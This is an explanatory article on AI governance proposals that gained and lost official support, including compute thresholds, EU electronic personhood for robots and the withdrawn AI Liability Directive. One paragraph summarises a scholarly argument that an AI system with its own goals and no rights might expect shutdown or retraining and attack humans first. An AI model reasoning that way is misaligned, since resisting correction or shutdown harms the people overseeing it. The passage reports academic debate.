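# Why AI governance proposals win official support and are then abandoned

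## How proposals gain official support and how they end

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Since 2017, several proposals have won the backing of a parliament, a government or the heads of leading AI companies, and then lost it. They include electronic personhood, a special legal status for robots; an EU directive on liability for harm from AI systems; calls to pause the training of the most capable models; and government licences for the companies that build them. US federal officials also dropped their rules that apply above a set amount of computing power, but California's governor vetoed one version of such rules before signing another, and the European Union kept its own.

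Few of these ideas disappeared for good. Some survived in one place after officials abandoned them in another, and in 2026 both pauses and licensing returned to the centre of debate.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so a law cannot simply list them. It needs a test that will still identify the right models in a few years.

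Several laws set compute thresholds, which place extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation. These are duties such as reporting to the government or testing for dangerous abilities. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as one addition or multiplication on numbers with decimal places, and a threshold is a number of FLOPs such as 10^25 or 10^26 (a one with 25 or 26 zeros after it). Developers can estimate how much computation they will use before training starts, which is a large part of the appeal of compute thresholds. But legislators are worried about what a model can do, and computation is only a proxy for that. A capability threshold measures abilities directly, through tests, but these can't be run until the model exists.

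A pause halts the training or release of the most capable models for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. Licensing requires developers to get government approval before they train or release a model. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists both among the field's concrete policy proposals.

### Kinds of endorsement, from weakest to strongest

Company testimony is the weakest kind of official support. A chief executive who tells a legislative committee that the government should license AI developers commits neither the company nor the committee. The company can change its position the next day without following any procedure, and it has little to lose except credibility. Testimony can still matter, because legislators who expected the whole industry to resist a rule learn that some companies might not.

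A non-binding resolution has the support of a majority of elected representatives but little legal force. The directly elected European Parliament, for example, amends and votes on EU laws but has no general power to propose them, though it can pass a resolution asking the European Commission to propose one. The Commission can defeat the resolution without a repeal, simply by declining the request and giving its reasons.

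The Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafts nearly all proposals for EU law. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments, amend and vote on those drafts, and normally they must agree on a single text before it becomes law. A Commission proposal is a much more serious endorsement than a resolution because it is a full legal text from the body that controls the start of the process, but it is not binding. The Commission can withdraw a proposal while negotiations continue, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that it must give grounds for doing so. The Parliament and the Council can also simply not act on a draft.

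A US president can act without waiting for Congress by issuing an executive order. *Executive Orders*, a report for Congress by Richards (2021), describes these orders as written instruments through which a president issues directives. The Constitution does not mention them, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. The main limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation*, is that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. A statute, by contrast, needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it.

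Because a president can issue an order alone, a later president can revoke it the same way, which is why Richards calls orders powerful but impermanent. Congress can also nullify an order that depends on power it delegated, but only by passing a law, which the president who issued the order could veto.

A bill passed by a legislature has survived committees, amendments and floor votes, and in that sense has far more support than an executive order. But it has no legal effect until the governor or president signs it or lets it become law unsigned, and that one person can stop it with a veto. The legislature can override the veto, but in Congress and in California this takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is hard to get.

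A law in force is the strongest endorsement a proposal can receive. To undo one, opponents generally need to pass another law or persuade a court to strike it down. In the US, Congress can also override state laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A law that remains in place can still lose much of its effect if legislators delay its start date or officials decline to enforce it.

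Support with more legal force on this scale is not always harder to withdraw. An executive order can bind federal agencies on the day it is signed, which no Commission proposal or unsigned bill can do, but a single signature can also revoke it. The form of support also affects how much explanation its end requires. A company may need little reason to drop a position it only ever stated at a hearing, but repealing a law in force takes a majority of the legislature, so there should be a bigger cause to find.

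### The ways a proposal ends

A proposal ends publicly when the Commission withdraws a draft, a governor or president vetoes a bill, or a new president revokes an order. Each of these acts has a date and usually a stated reason, but some get little notice. The Commission, for example, often announces its withdrawals in an annual work programme, alongside many others. Proposals can also end quietly, through omission or dilution. Omission means that the next text, whether a new draft, another bill or a follow-up strategy, leaves the idea out. Nobody votes against it, and a reader finds out only by comparing versions. Dilution keeps the idea's name but makes a duty voluntary.

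Proposals that are dropped quietly are harder to study than those rejected publicly, because nobody has to explain why they were dropped. The reasons given for a public rejection may not be the ones that decided the matter. An official writing a veto message, for example, has a strong incentive to choose reasons that will read well.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and nobody has solved it. Downs thought that the rise and fall of interest reflected a regular cycle more than any change in real conditions. It has five stages:

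1. Before the public notices, the condition already exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed. Objectively, things are often at their worst here.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, brings alarmed discovery. With it comes euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Part of the trouble is that the arrangements behind the problem also benefit someone, often millions of people. Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and congestion and gives its owners mobility.
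4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. The problem moves into a long limbo of lesser attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest".

On this account, an idea can fade without being shown to be wrong, because the public has seen what it would require and moved on. Downs also expected that the institutions and programmes governments create during the peak of attention would almost always persist, and that the problem might later recapture attention or become attached to whatever issue dominates next. So an old proposal should gain support more easily on its second appearance than a new one would.

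Downs's example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the US "War on Poverty" and still existed in 1972. A successor agency replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished the successor in 1981. But Head Start, a preschool programme that began at the Office, moved to another department and is still running.

Downs's theory needs some care when applied to AI because it describes public attention to problems, and a proposal can lose official support while the public is still alarmed. Downs also limited the cycle to problems that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI arguably meets the first two conditions but not the third, since new models and incidents keep it exciting. Later critics have objected that Downs neglected how attention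 can hold steady and how linked issues raise or lower interest in each other.

### Kingdon's windows

In a 1984 study of US federal policy on health care and transport, the political scientist John Kingdon examined why a government takes up a proposal at one moment and ignores it at another. Kingdon described three "streams" that run separately. In the first, officials come to recognise some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop policies, often for years, whether or not anyone has a use for them yet. The third is politics, which changes with elections, interest-group campaigns and public mood. A government is much more likely to take up a proposal when all three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window.

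A policy window may open without warning after a disaster or scandal, or on schedule when a programme comes up for renewal, but either way it is short. *Political Change Part 4 Finale* (2008), a blog essay on that year's US election, quotes Kingdon: "If a chance is missed, another must be awaited." Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close unused, often because attention shifts suddenly to another problem first. Supporters therefore do better to have a proposal ready before the event that creates demand for it.

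Often only two of the three streams meet. There may be a problem and a solution but no political will, or a receptive government and a worked-out proposal but no sense of an urgent problem. Sometimes there is alarm and political will but no workable proposal. In each case, an idea can gain a good deal of support and go no further.

The original theory focused on how ideas reach the agenda and explained less about what happens to them afterwards. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews several attempts to fill this gap. Herweg and colleagues (2015) split the window into an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, and a "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether it becomes policy. Øvald (2024) argues that the earlier window produces only a commitment, and that the real bargaining comes later, with a different set of people. If so, an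 idea can win wide approval and then vanish because its supporters approved it when doing so required little of them, before the people who could block it were involved.

This theory also explains how abandoned proposals can return. A proposal that misses its window stays with the specialists who developed it, and they can attach it to a new problem later. They can also take it to a different body, which political scientists call venue shopping. Signé gives the example of moving an issue between local and federal government to find a more sympathetic audience. One would therefore expect some proposals to fail in one capital and succeed in another.

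Downs and Kingdon differ on what happens before officials abandon a proposal. If Downs is right, public interest should decline first, and people should be talking about the proposal's costs as it does. In Kingdon's account, a proposal can end abruptly at the height of public interest, for instance when an election removes the officials who wanted it. Both theories are hard to refute, though. Critics have long asked whether Kingdon's framework yields testable hypotheses or only a vocabulary for describing events, and a determined reader can fit almost any history to it.

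### Four explanations and the evidence that would test them

Downs and Kingdon describe how reversals generally unfold, but not what caused any particular one. Possible causes include expert backlash, industry lobbying, framing shifts and capability surprises. Dates and documents can provide a partial check on each.

Expert backlash is public opposition from researchers, lawyers or ethicists who argue that a proposal is mistaken. To conclude that it caused a reversal, we would want evidence that experts objected before the decision and that the decision matched their objections. Ideally, officials would also have cited the critics. Backlash is a less likely cause if officials kept supporting the proposal for years after a critical open letter, or if experts were evenly split, since officials could then have found experts to support any decision.

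Companies and their trade groups lobby on nearly everything that affects them, including rules that survive, so lobbying alone is weak evidence that industry caused a proposal to be abandoned. The evidence is stronger if wording from a company's letter turns up in the next draft, or if officials reverse themselves after a run of meetings and grant what the company had asked for. It is weaker if the industry was divided, or if it had already won its changes and the proposal fell anyway. Khanal and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Signé, call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, present their own platforms as solutions, and fund research as well as lobbying. If they are right, some of the companies' influence will look like expert opinion or a change in the public mood, and records of formal meetings will understate it.

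A framing shift is a change in what people take a problem to be about, for example from safety to competitiveness. *From the population bomb to the birth dearth* quotes the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing as to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Economic frames may do well in Washington. Signé describes a study by Schiff (2024) in which public attention to AI on social media influenced the congressional agenda when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. Framing may have influenced a decision if officials changed their vocabulary before they made it. New language that appears only in the announcement of the decision looks more like a justification, and if it arrives with a new government, the election may explain both the language and the decision.

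A capability surprise is an unexpected advance or incident that changes what policymakers believe AI systems can do, or what it costs to build them. The nearest established concept is the focusing event, which *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes as sudden, rare and harmful, though a capability surprise need not harm anyone. A cheap model that matches expensive ones can cast doubt on a rule that relies on training compute. One official may conclude from the same news that regulation is urgent, and another that the proposed version is already obsolete. According to Signé, Birkland (1998) found that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows, and that the effect depends partly on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. A surprise a few weeks before a reversal is therefore only weak evidence that it caused the reversal.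 The evidence is much stronger if officials cited the event and changed the rule accordingly, for example by moving a threshold. If the withdrawal was already under way, or if governments that saw the same event moved in opposite directions, the surprise probably did not decide the outcome.

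## Electronic personhood for robots in the European Union

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued in their own names. Electronic personhood would have given robots some version of this status. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider the idea. The Commission never proposed it, and by 2020 Parliament had turned against it too.

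The Commission had given no public sign of wanting electronic persons before anyone signed the experts' open letter against them. Parliament had also asked for less than people often imply when they say the letter stopped a bad idea. The experts did have some good objections.

### From the 2016 draft to the 2017 resolution

Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through the European Parliament. Her draft for the Legal Affairs Committee, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May. Most of it covers subjects other than personhood. Delvaux wanted a register of advanced robots, a European robotics agency and a code of conduct for engineers, and she also addressed drones, care robots and jobs.

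On liability, Delvaux asked the Commission for a directive on the legal questions that robots would raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The Commission was to explore six options before writing it. Five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was a legal status under which at least the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations".

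The committee approved an amended version in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Robohub, *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017). Most headlines were about personhood. A Robohub op-ed, *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), called this a great shame because the code of conduct deserved more attention.

The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February. By then the liability proposals had changed a good deal:

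| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of robots | Electronic persons with rights and obligations | A status to consider "in the long run", mainly for paying damages |
| When a robot is more autonomous | Other parties bear less responsibility | Whoever trained the robot bears more |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability (no need to prove fault) as a rule | The Commission chooses between strict liability and a "risk management" approach |
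| A robot's fund | Could also hold investments, donations and payments for the robot's work | No mention of these |

The clause on personhood is paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). As in the draft, it is the last of six options that Parliament told the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" when assessing the impact of a future law. The final text omits the draft's general "rights and obligations" but keeps the idea of making robots "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also raises the slightly broader possibility of applying electronic personality wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, which could presumably include contracts.

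Two other passages show how little Parliament had committed itself to. Under paragraph 56, a human, not the robot, must for now bear the responsibility. An annex to the resolution lists what the directive should contain, including compulsory insurance and a back-up fund but not electronic persons. Parliament wanted the insurance scheme soon and was willing to have personhood considered for later.

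### The liability gap and a robot with its own money

Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, a manufacturer pays for damage that a defective product causes. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Other liability rules mostly require a human who could have foreseen the harm and avoided it. Parliament worried about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Such a robot might hurt someone in a way nobody could have predicted, without having any manufacturing defect, and the victim would have nobody to claim from.

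To see how personhood might help, suppose a delivery robot has a €50,000 fund, made up of contributions from its maker and owner and the fees it earns. (The figures are invented, and the example combines several of the draft's options.) The robot learns unsafe behaviour and wrecks a parked van worth €80,000. The van's owner claims against the robot, using its EU register number, without having to work out whether its maker, programmer or owner was to blame. The fund pays €50,000. The draft's limited liability option caps property damage claims at the value of the fund, so the van's owner loses the other €30,000. The cap would not apply if the robot injured a pedestrian, but someone else would then have to pay whatever the fund could not.

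Now suppose the robot is ordinary property, and the law makes its owner strictly liable and requires the owner to insure it. The van's owner still does not have to prove fault, and the insurer pays the full €80,000.

So strict liability with compulsory insurance closes the gap without any new kind of person. Parliament also listed limited liability as a separate option, for firms that pay into a fund or insure jointly. Firms could therefore have had it without robots becoming persons, even though one could argue that it is the real attraction of personhood, since limited companies encourage investment in much the same way. Personhood would have added a convenient defendant and perhaps a way for robots to make contracts. But Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that humans could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability,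 for instance by assigning a risky activity to a robot with very little money.

### Opposition before the vote

Objections to the idea, including from at least one major industry group, were well known long before the open letter. In June 2016 Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, the German engineering industry's association, told reporters that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. He also thought the framework would be "very bureaucratic" and stunt the development of robotics (Fortune, 2016).

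The European Parliament's verbatim record (2017) shows that members from several political groups opposed electronic personhood in the plenary debate of 15 February 2017. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal who later became prime minister, said that people could not be active and empowered users of robots if the law shifted all the responsibility onto robots or their manufacturers. Dita Charanzová, a Czech Liberal, dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction". Pavel Svoboda, a Czech Christian Democrat, supported the report but thought that electronic personhood was too far from foreseeable reality. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, objected that personhood would free makers and users from responsibility, which would delight powerful lobbies. However, the engineering industry's association said it opposed personhood, though it may not have spoken for all the firms it represents.

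The clause's defenders mostly said critics had misread it. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, pointed out that companies have legal personality too and that the report clearly treats robots as machines. Therese Comodini Cachia, who spoke for the centre-right European People's Party, said the report was prescriptive on only one point, that robots are not human.

The Liberals requested a separate vote on paragraph 59(f), and the clause survived, but other parts of the report did not. Delvaux's original draft suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results "for the purpose of taxation and social security contributions", and that member states should seriously consider a basic income. This would have laid the groundwork for a robot tax without imposing one. The version that reached the plenary asked only for a debate on new employment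 models and on whether tax and welfare systems were sustainable, with a basic income as one possibility. Members voted on that paragraph in two halves, according to the European Parliament's minutes (2017), and the half calling for this debate is missing from the adopted text. Newspapers often describe the result, not quite accurately, as the rejection of a robot tax. Kallas had told the plenary that such a tax would "simply kill innovation". Delvaux was pleased that the report had passed but accused a coalition of Liberals, Christian Democrats and Conservatives of ignoring citizens' fears about jobs.

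Parliament has published two different counts of the final vote. The European Parliament's press release (2017), issued that afternoon, gives 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. Parliament's database of procedures, in its entry *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138 with 20. Both present their figures as the vote on the whole resolution, so one must be wrong. The press release is probably right. The minutes list 28 roll-call votes on the report, 27 of them on single passages or amendments, and the database may have used the count from one of those. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives the same count as the press release, although it could have taken it from the press office.

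Genethique's *Delvaux report adopted*, on a bioethics campaign site, gives a third figure of 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions. This cannot be the final vote, because a request of this kind needs an absolute majority of all members, as EUbusiness noted before the plenary. In a Parliament of 751, that meant 376 votes. The narrow margin would fit a vote on one disputed clause much better.

### The open letter of 2018

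Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the open letter in March 2018, according to a signatory writing on the RENFORCE Blog (2018). The Commission was then drafting its first AI strategy. Nevejans warned in her appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, that the strategy "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". The European Parliament had commissioned her to write a study of Delvaux's draft in 2016. That study also advised against making robots legal persons, so Parliament had heard the main expert objection before it voted.

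Reported signatory counts differ because people kept signing. Nevejans had more than 100 signatures when the appeal went out. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) counted 156 on a letter dated 5 April, Agence Europe reported 162 on 13 April, and UP' Magazine gave 220. The opposition extended beyond academia, with industry leaders and politicians signing alongside AI and robotics researchers, lawyers, ethicists and doctors.

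The signatories argued on technical grounds that Parliament had misunderstood robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint of "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots". They also thought Parliament had only a superficial grasp of what self-learning and unpredictability mean in practice. If robots are less autonomous than Parliament assumed, investigators can usually trace the harm they cause to a human, and the liability gap shrinks or disappears.

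The legal argument worked by elimination. Paragraph 59(f) left the new status undefined, so the signatories went through the models it might follow:

- If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights such as dignity or a right to pay, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans.
- If they had the status of companies, there would have to be humans behind them to represent and direct them.
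- If the model was a trust, in which one party manages assets for another, a human trustee would still be responsible in the end.

The ethical objection overlapped with the first of these. Euronews (2018) quotes the signatories as calling the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and warning that it could breach human rights law. They asked the Commission for a workable legal framework that would support innovation and protect people, but they wanted personhood left out of it.

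Delvaux replied on 13 April that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had simply asked the Commission to analyse the consequences and explore the legal issues, Agence Europe reported. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Delvaux had also said that the aim was to start a discussion about liability and that personhood was not necessarily the best solution.

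Delvaux was right about human rights, since the adopted clause is about robots paying for damage and nothing in the resolution gives them dignity, pay or citizenship. The signatories' first legal argument would have been a fairer response to the 2016 draft, which left "specific rights" undefined. But Delvaux's reply understated the significance of the resolution as a whole. Parliament had formally requested a legislative proposal, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) explained, and paragraph 59(f) was one of the options to consider while preparing it.

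The technical criticism did address what Parliament had written. The resolution states that when a robot can take autonomous decisions, "the traditional rules will not suffice" to identify who should pay. Parliament offered little evidence for this claim about how robots behave and how courts would deal with them. The argument about companies also has some force, since humans would have had to put money into a robot's fund and manage it. That argument does not prove that the idea is incoherent, because a legislature can define a new status however it likes, but it does suggest that humans would still have been involved.

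### Whether the Commission ever meant to act

The public record suggests that the Commission was not about to propose electronic persons in April 2018. If it was, the letter may have stopped it.

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, answered for the Commission in the 2017 debate. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, from machine safety to data protection, and said that the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the product liability directive. He said Parliament's ideas would need wider consultation and analysis "before we can draw conclusions, including on the possible legislative needs". He did not mention electronic personality. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, told the chamber that the Commission's reticence was surprising.

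In May 2017 the Commission published its response to the resolution. According to the National Law Review, it covered work on product liability and safety rules, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. This was close to the insurance half of what Parliament had requested. COMECE, the joint body of the EU's Catholic bishops, later used the Commission's public consultation on the product liability directive to object to paragraph 59(f) of Parliament's resolution, although the Commission had made no such proposal.

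The strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, came out on 25 April 2018, about three weeks after the date on the letter. On liability, the Commission promised guidance on how to apply the existing directive and a report on possible gaps. It proposed no legal status for robots. The letter could have led the Commission to remove a passage on personhood at the last minute, and an earlier draft containing one would be strong evidence that it did. Without such a draft, the only sign that the Commission was tempted by the idea is Nevejans's own warning that the strategy "could" include it. She was campaigning for signatures, so she had good reason to take even a remote possibility seriously.

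The Commission's own advisers rejected electronic personhood in more detail in 2019. In June its High-Level Expert Group on AI urged policymakers not to create legal personality for AI systems, because doing so would undermine human accountability and create a serious moral hazard. In November *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a separate expert group on liability and new technologies, concluded that personhood was unnecessary for compensating victims. The group reasoned that the law can generally attribute harm caused by even fully autonomous technology to existing persons, and that where it cannot, placing new duties on those persons would work better than creating a new kind of legal person.

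The liability group also argued that an electronic person without assets could not compensate victims, so it would need a fund, which would in effect cap liability. Victims would then try to get past the cap by suing the humans behind the robot, much as creditors sometimes try to reach the owners of a limited company. The group took no position on possible uses of legal personality outside liability, such as in company law.

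Parliament reversed itself in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, since someone had nearly always built, deployed or interfered with a system that did harm. The German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, who had thanked Delvaux for the report in the 2017 debate, guided the resolution through Parliament. On the same day, Parliament adopted a resolution on intellectual property in which it called legal personality for AI inappropriate, partly because it might weaken incentives for human creators. The AI liability law that the Commission proposed in 2022 covered claims against humans and companies.

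Expert opinion therefore mattered, but probably less through the letter than through the advisers who gave officials a reasoned alternative. Parliament's 2020 reasoning is very close to that of the liability group. But a new Parliament had been elected in 2019, and the idea had lost its main sponsor because Delvaux was no longer a member. The industry group VDMA, the bishops and the roboticists all got the outcome they wanted, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. There was also less to abandon than it might seem, since the Commission only had to continue its existing work on product liability for the clause to lapse.

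### Legal personhood for AI since then

No EU law has made an AI system a legal person. Some US states have gone further and forbidden it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a similar list, which includes bodies of water and plants. These laws are at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about AI.

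Later bills deal with AI more directly. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, marriage and management roles in companies. It would also bar them from owning property, which would rule out the robot with its own fund. Humans and companies would remain responsible for harm. Missouri legislators introduced a similar bill the same year, and an Oklahoma bill for the 2026 session would also deny AI systems legal personhood.

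Some legal scholars still defend limited forms of electronic personhood. In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), Gunther Teubner rejected full personhood but proposed that the law treat autonomous software as an agent acting for its operator. The operator would then be liable for the software's wrongful decisions, roughly as an employer is for an employee's, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. This would fill the gap in liability that worried Parliament without giving the software any money or capping what victims could recover.

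In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go much further, arguing that sufficiently capable AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm. They are concerned more with human safety than with compensation or the AI's welfare. An AI system with its own goals and no legal rights, they argue, might expect humans to switch it off or retrain it, and would have little to lose by attacking first. If it could own things and trade, it would benefit from peace. The argument depends on AI systems having fairly stable goals and on courts being able to enforce their contracts. A critic might add that property would also give a hostile system more resources to fight with.

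*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, makes a more modest case. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up, granting only those that solve a particular problem. An AI agent that makes contracts, for example, could be given just enough legal identity for others to sanction it, without anyone first having to settle whether it is conscious. The proposal is close to paragraph 59(f), except that it concerns software agents, which need no robot body. The liability group's objection also applies to it, because a sanction has little effect on an agent that has nothing to lose.

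## The EU's AI Liability Directive

Electronic personhood was an early proposal for deciding who should pay when an AI system does harm. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a much more conventional approach, the AI Liability Directive, which would have left national law to decide who is liable while making it easier for victims to prove their case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that July.

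The directive was already in deep trouble when its withdrawal was announced. By France's account, most EU governments had expressed major reservations nine months earlier. They might well have blocked it without any pressure from Washington, although the withdrawal is commonly attributed to JD Vance, the US vice president, who attacked European tech regulation in Paris on the day of the announcement.

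### Disclosure and the presumption of causation

In most EU countries, someone seeking compensation generally has to prove that another person was at fault, that there was damage, and that the fault caused the damage. AI makes the last of these harder to prove. A victim may be able to show that a company was careless and that its AI system did something harmful, but not that the carelessness caused the system to do it.

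In October 2020, Parliament turned against personhood for AI and asked instead for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. (The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats uses such as recruitment and many medical devices as high-risk.) The Commission's public consultation a year later received 233 responses. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate, but many, especially smaller ones, could accept easing the burden of proof for claimants as long as it did not shift entirely to the defendant.

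The businesses mostly got their way. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) put off the question of strict liability to a review several years later and gave victims two tools in the meantime:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** A court could order a company that made or used a high-risk system to hand over relevant evidence, even before the victim sued. The victim would have to show that the claim was plausible and that the company had already refused to share the evidence. If a defendant in a lawsuit defied the order, the court would presume that it had broken the duty in question.
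- **A rebuttable presumption of causation.** If the victim proved fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, the court would assume that it had. The defendant could then try to prove otherwise.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads a glucose sensor and sets a patient's insulin doses automatically. The instructions require staff to recalibrate the sensor every day. One night the system gives the patient far too much insulin, causing a serious injury. The patient suspects that staff skipped the calibration, but the hospital will not release its records.

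| Step in the claim | Ordinary fault rules | Proposed directive |
|---|---|---|
| The patient suffered an injury | Patient proves it | Patient proves it |
| Staff skipped the calibration | Patient proves it, with whatever records national law makes available | Patient proves it, with records the court can order; if the hospital defies the order, the court presumes it |
| The skipped calibration led to the wrong dose | Patient proves it | Court presumes it if reasonably likely |
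| The wrong dose caused the injury | Patient proves it | Patient proves it |

The hospital could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the sensor was accurate that night anyway. It could also avoid the presumption by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Austrian government asked whether a company could escape the presumption simply by disclosing its records, in which case the two tools would have worked against each other.

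Neither tool was meant for cases where a human acted on an AI's advice, such as a nurse who read a recommended dose off a screen and decided to give it. The Commission reasoned that victims can trace such harm to a human decision in the usual way. Belgium, quoting the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, objected that companies could avoid the rules by having staff rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. The exclusion was large, because much of the AI used in hospitals, banks and recruitment advises humans.

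### Stalled in the Council

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), stakeholders and academics were already questioning the proposal's effectiveness, its fit with the AI Act and its possible effect on innovation. Parliament then suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent to the proposal from the start.

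The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive together with a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and the revision made much better progress. It counts software as a product, so it covers many of the accidents people feared from AI. The Council adopted it on 10 October 2024, and governments increasingly asked what a second directive would add.

The Commission was still pursuing the directive on 24 July 2024, when it sent the Council an *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024). The Austrian government thought the changes minimal. Hungary, which was chairing Council meetings, then asked the other governments for written comments.

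The Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024) contains replies from fourteen governments, but none from Germany or Spain. France recalled that at a meeting on 17 May, most governments had expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations, and it still did not want to resume them. It argued that French courts could already order parties to produce evidence and presume causation, and that the revised Product Liability Directive would also help victims. Finland strongly opposed requiring disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit, and Sweden doubted that it needed the EU's disclosure rules. Czechia found it hard to judge whether the directive was necessary when nobody had experience of such cases.

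Other governments complained that the directive would do too little for victims. The Netherlands liked the idea of a presumption but thought these conditions would make claims harder to prove under Dutch law than they already were. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed after the software recognised it. The victim would have to show that the software was to blame before getting any help from the presumption. Belgium thought the system too complicated for its benefit and would have preferred special rules for AI in the Product Liability Directive. Only Croatia clearly accepted the presumption as drafted.

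Hungary tried to address the complaints about complexity. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), dated 25 October, cut the article on causation from seven paragraphs to three. It also dropped the distinction between high-risk and other systems and the exception that had puzzled Austria. These changes should have pleased the Dutch and the Belgians, but they could not satisfy governments that wanted no directive at all. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that at a meeting on 11 November a large share of governments still saw no added value in the proposal, and that France, Italy and Denmark were particularly vocal in trying to kill it. Four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind, and France and Italy alone represent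 well over a quarter.

The directive still had some support. Poland, which took over the Council presidency from Hungary in January 2025, was interested in continuing work on it. In Parliament, Axel Voss, who was in charge of the file, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and hold a plenary vote in February 2026.

### The Paris speech

Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. That evening the Commission published its work programme for the year, Agence Europe reported in *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. An annex listed the directive among the proposals to be withdrawn, giving the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

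People understandably connected the two events. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, pointed out that the withdrawal came after Vance met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, at the summit. Wölken asked the Commission for its internal documents and sued when it delayed, according to Kroet in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*.

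But the speech had very little time to have this effect. The directive was one of more than 30 proposals on the list, which officials had presumably been preparing for weeks. The list also included a plan for a European Monetary Fund and a regulation on the protection of wild plants and animals. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) notes that the Commission also cited the lack of a foreseeable agreement when it dropped an obscure proposal on the assignment of claims. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Withdraws AI Liability Directive*, the EU laws that Vance singled out were the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, both already in force.

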